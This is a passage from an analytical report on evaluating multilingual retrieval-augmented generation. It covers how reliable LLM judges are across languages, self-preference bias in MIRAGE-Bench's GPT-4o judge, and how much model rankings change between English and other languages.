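If GPT-4o handles Yoruba poorly, the Yoruba ranking in MIRAGE-Bench is unreliable even if the rest of the method works well. Thakur and colleagues did not check GPT-4o's judgments against those of native speakers in any of the eighteen languages.

Such checks are often missing in the languages where they matter most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges on text in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human labels or known correct answers in at least one language, though not always the one where a check was needed. One group built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers report no comparison, and three of them, including MIRAGE-Bench, rank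 or score text in low-resource languages.

### MEMERAG

*MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) provides RAG answers that native speakers labeled sentence by sentence. Anyone can test an automatic judge by running it on the same sentences and counting how often it agrees with the speakers.

The languages are English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi, with 250 questions in each. The questions come from MIRACL, so native speakers wrote them too. The researchers left out questions whose answers change over time, such as an actor's age, and supplied five passages per question, at least one of them relevant. Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama-3 each answered 50 questions per language, and no two models answered the same question.

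For each of the 2,322 sentences in the answers, an annotator decided whether the passages supported it (faithfulness) and whether it had anything to do with the question (relevance). One model, asked when Julia Child wrote her French cookbook, included a sentence naming her two co-authors. The annotator marked it as supported and as useful context.

In an early trial, annotators agreed poorly on faithfulness, scoring 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers gave annotators a flow chart, agreement rose to 0.84–0.93, depending on the language. But these figures come from only ten questions per language, or 13 to 31 sentences. A companion set, in which five people labeled every sentence, is better evidence. Agreement there was 0.72 in French, 0.75 in German, 0.83 in English and 0.91 in Spanish and Hindi. People can therefore agree fairly well on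 whether a passage supports a sentence. Most labels in the main set come from a single annotator, though, so some will be wrong.

The next table shows the percentage of each model's sentences that annotators marked as supported. Cruz Blandón and colleagues do not disclose which model is which.

| Model | Sentences, all languages | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
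| LLM-A | 615 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 58.6 | 59.6 | 73.2 |
| LLM-B | 315 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 88.2 | 58.6 | 84.9 |
| LLM-C | 315 | 61.4 | 69.8 | 68.1 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| LLM-D | 743 | 67.3 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| LLM-E | 334 | 77.2 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 59.2 | 73.3 |

LLM-B has the highest average, at 79%. LLM-A and LLM-D wrote about twice as much as the others and have the lowest averages, at 64% and 62%. LLM-B came first in three languages and last in French. Chance could explain much of this, because a score for one model in one language may be based on only about sixty sentences, and each model answered different questions. Annotators marked 74% of the Hindi sentences as supported, compared with 65% of the English ones.

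### How well the judges did

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested four judges on faithfulness and scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported sentences that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. Guessing gives 50. In the table, the short prompt only asks for a verdict. The detailed prompt adds the annotators' guidelines on what makes a sentence unsupported and tells the judge to reason before deciding.

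| Judge | Prompt | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Short | 59.8 | 61.1 | 53.8 | 59.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Detailed | 68.4 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Short | 60.1 | 71.9 | 63.7 | 68.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Detailed | 62.5 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Detailed | 62.6 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 75.1 |
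| Llama 3.2 11B | Detailed | 60.2 | 60.0 | 59.1 | 65.0 | 65.2 |

With the short prompt, GPT-4o mini did little better than guessing in Spanish. Its average over the five languages was 59.7 with that prompt, 71.6 with the guidelines alone and 71.7 with guidelines and reasoning, so nearly all of the improvement came from the guidelines.

With the detailed prompt, three of the four judges did worst in English and three did best in Hindi. The English answers seem to have been harder to judge, since the judges surely don't read Hindi better than English. Annotators classed 41% of the English sentences as logical conclusions from the passages, which a judge has to work out, but only 6% of the Hindi ones. In Hindi, 41% were direct paraphrases. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because annotators agreed much less on these finer labels (0.63 in English and 0.18 in Hindi) than on whether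 a sentence was supported. Because the answers differ between languages, MEMERAG is a poor guide to which language a judge handles best, though it is useful for comparing judges within a language.

The judges were also more likely to accept an unsupported sentence than to reject a supported one. In French, GPT-4o mini accepted 87% of the supported sentences but rejected only 60% of the unsupported ones, and Llama 3.2 90B rejected only 34%. Both had the most trouble with sentences that slightly changed the certainty or meaning of a passage. GPT-4o mini caught eight of thirty such sentences in French.

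All four judges are from 2024, but newer ones have barely improved on their scores. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 and Qwen3.8-27B on 2,034 of the sentences. They scored 73.5 and 74.1, compared with a best average of 72.6 in 2025. The comparison is only approximate, because the 2026 paper used its own prompts, required a sentence to be relevant as well as supported, and gave the models little or no room to reason. The newer judges may also be right in some cases where they disagree with a lone annotator. Running them on the companion set and counting only sentences on which all five annotators agree would test this.

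### The same answer in different languages

A judge should give the same verdict on an answer and on its exact translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with five models, five tasks and 25 languages. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, and conclude that it averaged about 0.3, which they consider too low for the judges to be reliable. (The values in their results table average even less, about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.)

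These numbers look worse than the behavior behind them. Every answer that Fu and Liu gave the judges was correct, so a good judge says "correct" nearly every time, and two sets of verdicts would agree almost always by chance. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, which makes $p_e$ about 0.954. Its kappa of 0.14 then corresponds to an observed agreement of 96%, meaning its verdicts in two languages differed on about one answer in 25.

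On mathematics problems, the judges' verdicts were seriously inconsistent across languages. By the same calculation, GPT-4o's verdicts in two languages agreed 80% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B's only 59%. Fu and Liu report that Llama's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English verdicts no more often than expected by chance.

A test with only correct answers also can't detect a judge that accepts everything. In their 2026 study, Liu, Fan and Fu paired each of 311 exam questions once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 reached a kappa of 0.95 and gave the same verdict as in English 97.8% of the time. Part of the rise in kappa from 0.3 is due to the better test design, but the best judges of 2026 are consistent on this kind of task.

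Cheaper judges are less reliable outside English. Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each verdict instead of writing text, matched its own English verdicts 93.4% of the time on average, but only 77.5% in Yoruba. In low-resource languages, most of the changed verdicts came from Jev accepting wrong answers it had rejected in English. A judge with this fault would credit weak models for bad Yoruba answers, making them look closer to strong models. Agreement was 96.8% in Albanian, also a low-resource language, so low-resource status alone doesn't predict where a judge will fail.

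### Agreement with native speakers

A judge that is consistent across languages can still be wrong in the same way in all of them. The few comparisons between automatic judges and speakers of low-resource languages give mixed results.

One of the worst results is for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), the automatic judges' scores for grammar correlated moderately with those of native speakers (0.46), but their scores for whether a text was proper Bashkir hardly correlated at all (0.16, which could be chance). On that criterion, the judges ranked GPT-2, a model from 2019, above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while the speakers ranked GPT-2 lower.

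*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports much better results for translations. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with those of native speakers at above 0.86 in French and Indonesian, and at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The judge could compare each translation with the source text, which probably helped. Gemini 3 Flash is also a newer model, and Khmer and Javanese have far more text online than Bashkir.

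*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human preferences between pairs of general chatbot answers in seven languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, and tested twelve judges from 2024 and 2025 on them. As in MEMERAG, the judges agreed with people most in Hindi. The annotators' habits may explain this. Judges seldom declare a tie, and the Hindi annotators rated only 2% of pairs as tied in overall quality, compared with 33.5% for the Urdu annotators. The language itself can hardly explain that gap, because Hindi and Urdu are so similar in everyday speech. Only one person labeled each pair, so the data can't separate a judge's poor performance in a language from an annotator's unusual standards.

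Fluency grades are a particular worry because MIRAGE-Bench uses a small language model to assign them. In *M-GATE* (2026), Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený of the translation company RWS asked more than fifty models whether sentences in thirty languages were grammatical. Linguists wrote the sentences around rules that English lacks and kept the ones that models found hardest. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most scored near 0. The models erred mainly by accepting ungrammatical sentences. Ordinary mistakes are easier to spot than these, but a high fluency grade from a language model is still weak evidence that a Finnish or Kinyarwanda speaker would find the text correct.

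### Self-preference in MIRAGE-Bench

MIRAGE-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge and GPT-4 to write its reference answers. Both are also among the models being ranked, and they finish on top. Llama-3 (8B), which is also ranked, grades fluency and agreement in meaning with GPT-4's answers. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may favor models from its own family, and say they could not afford to try Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini Pro as judges.

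The reference answers and Llama's grades affect only the surrogate judge, because GPT-4o compared the replies without them. GPT-4's reference answers therefore did not help OpenAI's models lead the original ranking, though having GPT-4o as the judge may have.

Llama's role seems fairly harmless. *Play Favorites* (2025), which estimates judges' bias toward their own answers, found that Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. In seven languages, Thakur and colleagues also trained the surrogate without the two features that Llama grades, and its agreement with GPT-4o's ranking fell by 0.03 or less on Kendall's tau. But this run still included two measures of word overlap with GPT-4's answers, and they report no run without any GPT-4 reference. Such a run would still measure agreement with GPT-4o, so it couldn't reveal a bias in GPT-4o itself.

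Other research makes some bias likely. *Play Favorites* reports that GPT judges gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of other GPT models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family and found a self-preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of them. But this preference doesn't always extend to other models in the family. GPT-4o mini favored its own answers by 10 points but underrated GPT-4's by 7.

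Self-preference of 5 to 11 points would raise a model's win rate against an equally good model from 50% to between 55% and 61%, roughly a gain of 0.2 to 0.45 on the Bradley-Terry scale. In Thakur's example of three models with scores of 2.24, 2.01 and 1.34, that could swap the first two but could not move the third to the top. Self-preference might therefore decide whether GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B leads in some language, but it can't explain why both are far ahead of a model with two billion parameters.

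MIRAGE-Bench's design can't show which of the top models is really better. GPT-4o may prefer GPT-4's replies because they resemble its own or because they are good, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that separating the two takes an independent judgment of quality. MIRAGE-Bench doesn't include one. Showing the replies in random order doesn't correct for a preference for a style. Thakur and colleagues also argue that fixed criteria prevent a bias toward long answers, but they don't report a test of this.

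A partial check for self-preference would be fairly cheap, because the models' replies are public. Of the 171 pairs of models, 48 match an OpenAI model with one from another developer. Judging those pairs again on a hundred questions in each of the eighteen languages would cost roughly $2,500 to $5,000 per judge at the original price. If judges from two other companies also ranked GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, self-preference would be a poor explanation for their lead.

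This check is harder to arrange in low-resource languages. Few models write good Yoruba, and only those models are plausible judges of it, so nearly every capable judge is also one of the models being tested.

### Several judges

A majority vote among judges from different developers dilutes each judge's preference for its own model family, but it helps less with accuracy. When Fu and Liu combined three open-weight models, the vote usually beat the worst of the three. It was more consistent than the best of them on yes-or-no verdicts in only two of five tasks.

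Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28). In 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A vote of those five scored slightly below the best single judge. Three judges cost roughly three times as much as one, and a unanimous verdict on a Yoruba answer may only mean that they all misread it the same way.

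### Translating into English first

A developer can also translate the answers into English and judge the translations. In the translation part of *M-GATE*, Burkert and colleagues have a model translate an English text into another language, such as Kinyarwanda, and back. Three judges then compare the two English versions, so none of them needs to know Kinyarwanda.

Translating a RAG answer into English before judging it would mean translating the passages too, and any translation error would count against the answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares a judge's scores for original replies and their English translations. The scores were close in well-resourced languages, but in Zulu the translated replies received more extreme scores. A fluent translation also hides bad grammar, so this method can test whether the facts are right but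 not whether a Zulu speaker would find the answer readable. The method is cheap, but it is again weakest in the languages where judges need the most help.

### Checklists of required facts

A judge has an easier task when it is given a list of the facts that a good answer must contain, because it only has to look for each fact instead of deciding which of two answers is better. *MSQA* (2026) suggests that this can work well. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether replies contained a known short answer, and human annotators agreed with 98% of its decisions overall and at least 95.5% in every language. It was no more lenient toward its own replies.

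People would have to write the lists, as NIST's assessors do for RAGTIME. At a hundred questions per language, MIRAGE-Bench would need 1,800 lists, written by people who can read the passages. The same lists could be used for every model, and they would replace GPT-4's answers as the reference. The lists wouldn't catch false statements that a model adds to the required facts, so the benchmark would still need a separate check of faithfulness.

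### Native speakers

Most research groups can't afford to pay native speakers to repeat all of GPT-4o's comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators took 12 minutes per pair and earned $25 an hour, so each comparison cost about $5. At that rate, the 17,100 comparisons per language in MIRAGE-Bench would cost about $85,000 for one language and about $1.5 million for all eighteen.

Labeling each answer separately is far cheaper than comparing pairs, because adding models increases the number of pairs much faster than the number of answers. Cruz Blandón and colleagues' English annotators needed about five and a half minutes per answer. At that speed and the same pay, one person could label a hundred answers from each of nineteen models for about $4,400 per language, or $78,000 for eighteen languages. That is less than half the minimum cost of MIRACL's questions and labels. The real cost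 would be higher because MIRAGE-Bench supplies about ten passages per question instead of five, and adding a second or third annotator would double or triple it.

A developer who only wants to know whether a judge is usable in Yoruba could pay a speaker about $230 to label a hundred answers, which would take about nine hours. If the judge agreed with the speaker on 75 of them, the true agreement rate would probably be between 66% and 83%. That range is narrow enough to reject a judge that can't read Yoruba, but too wide to choose between two that can.

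## How far do model rankings change when more languages are added?

Thakur and colleagues call the model rankings in MIRAGE-Bench "usually stable" across languages, with a few exceptions such as Gemma-1.1 (7B) and Command R. Their scores support this for the four strongest models. For the other fifteen, the English order predicts the order in Spanish, French or German fairly well, but the order in Swahili or Telugu poorly. All the scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments, so they reflect any biases it has.

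### The top four

Thakur and colleagues list a Bradley-Terry score for each of the nineteen models in each language, with a 95% confidence interval. The scores within a language average zero, so they only compare a model with the others in that language. Llama-3 (70B) scores 1.08 in English and 1.75 in Swahili, so it is further above the average in Swahili, but its Swahili answers could still be worse than its English ones. The scores can therefore show changes in ranking, but not how much worse all the models do outside English.

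The Yoruba scores in the table are unusable because they are identical to the Thai scores, including the intervals. This is probably a copying error, since the paper reports different surrogate judge results for the two languages (a Kendall's tau of 0.946 in Thai and 0.906 in Yoruba), so separate Yoruba verdicts must exist. Anyone could recalculate the scores from the public verdicts. Without Yoruba, seventeen languages remain.

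GPT-4o and GPT-4 are the top two models in every language except Finnish, where Llama-3 (70B) comes second by a margin well within the error. GPT-4o leads in eleven languages and GPT-4 in six, but their intervals overlap in every language except Spanish, Finnish and Swahili, where GPT-4o is ahead. Llama-3 (70B) and Mixtral (8x22B) complete the top four everywhere except in Telugu, where Gemma-1.1 (7B) is fourth and Mixtral sixth. A buyer in 2024 who could afford any of the nineteen models and chose GPT-4o for its English score would not have made a clear mistake in any of the seventeen languages.

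Below the top four, some models' ranks vary widely between languages. Gemma-1.1 (7B) is fourth in Telugu but last in German and Chinese. Phi-3 (small) is sixth in English and last in Hindi, and Command R is fifth in Chinese and fourteenth in Swahili. GPT-3.5 ranks lowest in English (thirteenth) and highest in Finnish and Swahili (fifth in both).

### Counting reversed pairs

Thakur and colleagues don't report how well the model rankings agree between languages, but their scores are enough to calculate the agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models in two rankings.

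French makes a short example. Number the models from 1 to 19 by their place in English, then list them in their French order:

2, 1, 3, 4, 9, 7, 8, 13, 10, 6, 5, 14, 12, 11, 15, 17, 16, 19, 18

A pair is reversed wherever a larger number stands before a smaller one. The 9 is Aya-23, which is ninth in English and fifth in French. It stands before 7, 8, 6 and 5, which makes four reversed pairs. The 13 is GPT-3.5, and it stands before 10, 6, 5, 12 and 11, which makes five more. Going through the whole list gives 22 reversed pairs out of 171, so 149 are in the same order:

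$$\tau = \frac{149 - 22}{171} = 0.74$$

Some reversals would occur even if language made no difference, because each score depends on which hundred questions GPT-4o judged. The English intervals extend about 0.22 on each side, which puts the standard error of a score near 0.11. With errors of that size, repeating the English comparison on a hundred new questions would reverse roughly ten pairs, for a tau of about 0.88. This estimate assumes the models' errors are independent, which is only approximately true. French has about twice as many reversals as expected from chance alone.

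The next table gives the same count for all sixteen languages other than English. The last column counts only clear reversals, in which the two models' intervals don't overlap in either English or the other language.

| Language | Reversed pairs (of 171) | Kendall's tau with English | Clear reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21 | 0.75 | 0 |
| French | 22 | 0.74 | 0 |
| German | 26 | 0.70 | 0 |
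| Korean | 26 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Russian | 26 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Japanese | 28 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Indonesian | 30 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Chinese | 31 | 0.64 | 6 |
| Hindi | 31 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Persian | 31 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Arabic | 35 | 0.59 | 8 |
| Finnish | 36 | 0.58 | 6 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.58 | 11 |
| Bengali | 38 | 0.56 | 8 |
| Swahili | 46 | 0.46 | 13 |
| Telugu | 53 | 0.38 | 14 |

The average tau is 0.62. In Telugu, almost a third of all pairs are in the opposite order from English.

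### Which reversals are real

Of the 516 reversals in the table, 102 (about one in five) are clear, and the rest could be due to chance. Many of these involve models in the middle of the English ranking, where scores are too close for exact ranks to mean much. For example, Qwen2 (7B) ranks fifth in English and Command R+ tenth, but their intervals overlap, as they do for about 50 of the 171 model pairs in English.

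Overlapping confidence intervals are easy to miss when a leaderboard shows only ranks. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, researchers at Cohere and Google found that multilingual tests often have fewer than 500 prompts per language and rarely include significance tests. MIRAGE-Bench has only a hundred judged questions per language, but its results include confidence intervals.

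The rule for clear reversals is strict enough that the last column will miss some real ones. A clear reversal requires intervals that don't overlap in two languages, and two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the difference between the scores is so large that chance would produce it less than once in a hundred times. A few of the 102 clear reversals pass only narrowly, so rounding the intervals slightly differently could change the count for a language by one or two.

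Korean and German have the same tau, but Korean has nine clear reversals and German has none. In German, the order changes mostly among models that are close together. In Korean, Phi-3 (small) falls from sixth to eighteenth and clearly loses to models it clearly beats in English. The Korean changes matter much more to a buyer, but tau alone doesn't show the difference.

Two models are involved in 81 of the 102 clear reversals. Phi-3 (small), which does much better in English than in most other languages, is involved in 55. Gemma-1.1 (7B), which is unusually good in Telugu, Swahili and Thai for a model with its English score, is involved in 35, including nine with Phi-3. Without these two models, the ranking is more stable. Tau rises from 0.38 to 0.54 in Telugu and from 0.46 to 0.60 in Swahili, although both values remain well below the 0.78 for French. How stable a ranking looks therefore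 depends a good deal on which models are in it, and nineteen models are a small sample.

Model rankings in the low-resource languages are much closer to one another than to the English ranking. Tau is 0.73 between Swahili and Telugu, 0.71 between Bengali and Telugu, and 0.77 between Bengali and Swahili, about the same as between French and English. Swahili and Telugu are unrelated and use different scripts, so the most likely explanation is that models with broad language training do well in all three. If a developer serving Telugu speakers can't get a Telugu test, a Swahili test would probably be a better guide than an English one. Another possibility is that GPT-4o judges replies in all three languages in the same crude way, for example by favoring any reply in the right language. Having native speakers judge the replies in two of the languages would show which explanation is right.

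### Choosing between two models

Suppose that a developer in 2024 was choosing between Phi-3 (small) and GPT-3.5 on the basis of English scores, which are 0.198 and −0.314. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Phi-3's reply should win 62.5% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.198 + 0.314)}} = 0.625$$

The intervals narrowly miss overlapping, so the developer would have had reasonable grounds for choosing Phi-3. In Swahili, however, GPT-3.5 scores 1.006 and Phi-3 scores −1.937. That difference of 2.943 corresponds to a 95% win rate for GPT-3.5 over Phi-3.

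Models that are practically tied in English can differ clearly in other languages, and a count of reversals leaves these cases out. Qwen2 (7B) and Phi-3 (small) score 0.256 and 0.198 in English, close enough that a developer might choose between them on price or speed. Yet Qwen2 is clearly ahead in thirteen of the other sixteen languages, with an expected win rate of 92% in Hindi. Phi-3 is clearly better in German, and there is no clear difference in Spanish or French. None of these results counts as a clear reversal, because neither model was clearly better in English.

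Nine of the nineteen models have at most eight billion parameters, a limit that may matter to someone who wants to run one on a single graphics card. Qwen2 (7B) has the best English score of the nine. In the other languages, the only small models that clearly beat it are Phi-3 (small) in German and Gemma-1.1 (7B) in Swahili and Telugu. The small model with the best English score is therefore a decent choice in most languages, though the runner-up in English would be a very poor one.

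### What an average rank hides

Thakur and colleagues sort their leaderboard by each model's average rank across the languages. The next table shows the average, best and worst ranks of six models over the seventeen usable languages.

| Model | Average rank | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | 7.2 | 5 (six languages) | 14 (Swahili) |
| Command R+ | 7.5 | 5 (Persian, Telugu) | 11 (German) |
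| Qwen2 (7B) | 8.6 | 5 (English, Bengali, Thai) | 14 (German) |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 5 (Finnish, Swahili) | 13 (English) |
| Gemma-1.1 (7B) | 13.5 | 4 (Telugu) | 19 (German, Chinese) |
| Phi-3 (small) | 14.9 | 6 (English) | 19 (Hindi) |

Cohere's Command R has a slightly better average rank than Command R+, which is three times its size. Command R is clearly better in Korean and Russian, but in Swahili it ranks fourteenth and Command R+ ranks sixth. The larger model should win 85% of comparisons between the two in Swahili, 78% in Bengali and 73% in Telugu. Their averages are almost equal because Command R ranks a few places higher in many languages, which offsets its much lower rank in a few. A buyer who relied on average rank could therefore choose the cheaper Command R for a language in which it is much worse.

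The choice of languages therefore affects the rankings. If MIRAGE-Bench had included two more languages like Swahili and two fewer like Korean, Command R+ would have had the better average. Gemma's average of 13.5 would discourage a developer in Hyderabad from choosing it, although only three of the nineteen models do better in Telugu. Slator cites Cohere and Google researchers who recommend publishing scores for each language and task instead of relying on an overall average.

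Judging fewer questions to save money can also lose information about where a model is weak. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Wei, 2026) compares methods for estimating a model's results on a full multilingual benchmark from a small part of it. The methods that best reproduced the overall ranking were not always the best at finding each model's weak areas. Wei's own method chooses questions from every group of abilities and then predicts the answers to the rest. With 10% of the questions, the share of the models' three weakest areas that it found was 9 percentage points higher than with the best existing method, on average over eight benchmarks. With 5%, the lead was 3.9 points.

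### Why the order changes

Training data is the most obvious cause, since developers concentrate on different languages. Thakur and colleagues list the languages that Cohere officially supports in Command R: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. The model has its lowest rankings in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, which are not on the list. But the list also omits Hindi and Indonesian, where the model ranks fifth, and Finnish, Persian and Russian, where it ranks sixth. A language's absence from the list is therefore a reason to test the model in that language, but not a reliable sign that it will do badly.

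Mixtral's developers trained it on English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. French, German and Spanish are also the three languages with no clear reversals. Most developers probably have plenty of text in these languages, and much of what a model learns from English carries over to them, so a model that does well in English usually does well in them too.

Gemma-1.1 (7B)'s Chinese score of −2.04 is harder to explain, because it is clearly below the −1.27 of the two-billion-parameter version. The larger model is very unlikely to be worse at Chinese, but it may have failed to follow the instructions in the prompt. These are in English and ask for a reason, citations in square brackets and an answer in a fixed format, all in the language of the question. Thakur and colleagues refined the prompt mostly by looking over the models' replies. A model that drops the format or answers in English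 could rank at the bottom without being bad at Chinese. The replies are public, so someone who reads Chinese could probably find the cause in an hour.

If the prompt was the problem, better instructions might move Gemma up several places. Chirkova and colleagues' experiment also suggests that prompts can affect rankings, since translating the instruction helped Command R but hurt another model. A ranking made with one English prompt partly measures how well each model handles that prompt, and a developer who adjusts the instructions for each model may get a different order.

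The questions and passages also differ between languages. Telugu questions come with an average of six passages each, compared with about ten in most other languages, so a model that handles long prompts badly has an advantage in Telugu. But differences in subject matter probably don't explain much of the reordering, since Hupkes and Bogoychev found the same model ranking with local and translated questions.

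A test with the same content in every language avoids this doubt. Cohere's *Global MMLU* is one of the largest, with human-checked exam questions in 42 languages. It supplies no passages, so models answer from memory, and a change in rank between English and Telugu could reflect what the models know as well as how well they read. It is a useful check on general ability in a language, but it can't confirm or refute MIRAGE-Bench's results on answering from supplied text.

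### Rankings of newer models

The nineteen models date from 2023 and 2024, and few people would choose any of them today. Thakur and colleagues used the surrogate judge to rank four slightly newer models, without GPT-4o comparisons. Gemma-2 (27B) came fourth overall, thirteen places above Gemma-1.1 (7B), and Llama-3.1 (70B) came fifth, two places below the older Llama-3 (70B). Gemma-2 is about four times as large as Gemma-1.1, so its higher rank doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training. These are overall ranks from a surrogate whose accuracy on unseen models varied greatly between languages.

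The closest evidence on search with 2026 models comes from Zeng and colleagues' CocoonBench. The best prompt language differed between models, so language still affects current models unevenly. But CocoonBench has too few tasks per language to rank models in any language except English and Chinese, and Lu and colleagues' XBCP has questions only in English, so neither can be used to repeat the comparison of English and Telugu rankings with current models.

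Rankings of retrievers also change with the language. *VisR-Bench* (2025) compares retrievers that search text with multimodal models that search images of the pages. BGE-M3, which searches text, beat all the image-based models by a wide margin in Finnish and Czech, although the image-based models did well in some other languages. BM25, which only matches words, outperformed many large models in Vietnamese. Some of these differences may come from how the benchmark's text was prepared, which made a large difference in Asenov and colleagues' tests. A buyer would still have had to test retrievers in each language to find the best one for the documents as they were.

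*VisR-Bench* also tests the effect of training data directly by comparing two versions of the same image-based retriever, one trained only on English data and the other with more languages added. The second version did better in several languages, which supports the idea that the choice of training languages can change the order of otherwise similar systems.

The most recent large comparison covers voice agents, which carry out tasks by talking with a caller. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow, scores these agents on the accuracy of the result and the quality of the conversation. The original test was mainly in English. On 2 December 2026, ServiceNow published a multilingual version, described in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026). It covers six agents and 213 business scenarios in nine languages, with the same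 tasks and business rules in each language.

All six agents did worse in other languages than in English, according to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026). Le Fil IA is a French news site that publishes AI-written summaries without human review, so its figures deserve some caution. On the first attempt, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on average, and the conversation score was 11 points lower. Accuracy fell most in Japanese, by an average of 35 points, followed by Korean at 26. It fell least in German, by 6 points.

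The losses were uneven enough to change the ranking. Cartesia's agent fell from 0.86 in English to 0.32 in Japanese, and ElevenAgents fell from 0.79 to 0.26, leaving both behind Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, which scored 0.50 in Japanese. The average loss across all six agents was 35 points, so the other four must have lost about 26 on average, compared with more than 50 each for Cartesia and ElevenAgents. A company that chose Cartesia for its English score would have had a much worse agent in Japanese than one that chose Gemini.

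Le Fil IA also reports that Cartesia's agent passed 86% of scenarios in English but only 7% in all nine languages, and that no agent exceeded 12% on the nine-language measure. An agent that fails a scenario in one language gets no credit for it, so Cartesia's Japanese result alone limits its score to 32%. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success in each language would pass only 39% of scenarios in all nine if its failures were independent. The low figures should concern a company that wants one agent for all its markets, but they don't mean that the agents usually fail in any particular language.

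The results for voice agents don't carry over directly to written RAG, because a voice agent can also fail by mishearing a Japanese surname or order number. *τ-Multilingual* (2026) is designed to help separate speech errors from other failures. It runs 150 tasks in each of six languages, with three families of voice agents and also in writing with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The written test uses different models, so a gap between the voice and written results can't be attributed to speech alone. A smaller experiment in Hindi and Mandarin replaces the Latin-alphabet names in the customer database with names in the local script. This tests for a problem that written systems could also have if their passages and users spell names differently.

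Companies are also starting to publish their own multilingual rankings. In September 2026, the translation company LILT launched AURORA, a leaderboard of leading models on business tasks in languages other than English (LILT, 2026). LILT sells language services, so it has an interest in showing that languages differ. Such a leaderboard could still help buyers if it includes separate results and error margins for each language.

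### Will the differences disappear as models improve?

It seems reasonable to expect that language will matter less as models improve. Newer models train on more text in more languages, and their tokenizers split Hindi into far fewer pieces than GPT-4's did. If every model eventually answers well in every language, buyers can rely on English scores with little risk.

However, a smaller gap between languages does not in itself make rankings more stable. One can think of a model's score in a language as the sum of three parts:

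$$s_{m,l} = a_m + b_l + c_{m,l}$$

Here $a_m$ is the general strength of model $m$, $b_l$ is how easy language $l$ is for all models, and $c_{m,l}$ is how far the model's score in that language departs from what $a_m$ and $b_l$ alone would give. The gap between English and Swahili that all models share is part of $b_l$, so it lowers every model's score by the same amount and can't change their order. Two models change places only when the difference between their $c_{m,l}$ values is larger than the difference between their $a_m$ values.

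Suppose that two models score 80 and 60 in English. If the first loses 10 more points than the second in Swahili, it still leads. Later versions score 95 and 92 in English. Now the order reverses if the first loses just 4 more points than the second. As leading models get closer in general strength, small differences in how they handle particular languages can change the ranking more often. These reversals also matter less, because the model wrongly chosen on its English score is only one point worse in Swahili.

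MIRAGE-Bench offers some support for the optimistic view. Its strongest models hardly change rank between languages, and its most erratic models are small. If the small models of 2026 were trained on languages as broadly as the large models of 2024, they should be less erratic too. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues' results fit this, since newer models varied less between languages than the older Llama-3.1 in recognizing unsolvable problems. But if GPT-4o favors models from its own family when it judges answers, the top of the MIRAGE-Bench ranking may look more stable than it is.

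The strongest evidence against the idea that language gaps shrink as models improve comes from tests of agents. In Costa-jussà's test, the gap between English and other languages was no smaller for larger models. The worst-affected agent lost almost 10 points more than the least affected, enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar English scores. In December 2026, *EVA-Bench* found even larger differences between agents in Japanese. Both tests involve long tasks in which one misunderstanding can spoil the result, whereas MIRAGE-Bench requires only a short answer based on about ten passages. Language differences may therefore fade first in simple question answering and last longest in agents that search and act over many steps. Companies are now moving from simple question answering to such agents, so English scores may not become a more reliable guide for them as models improve.
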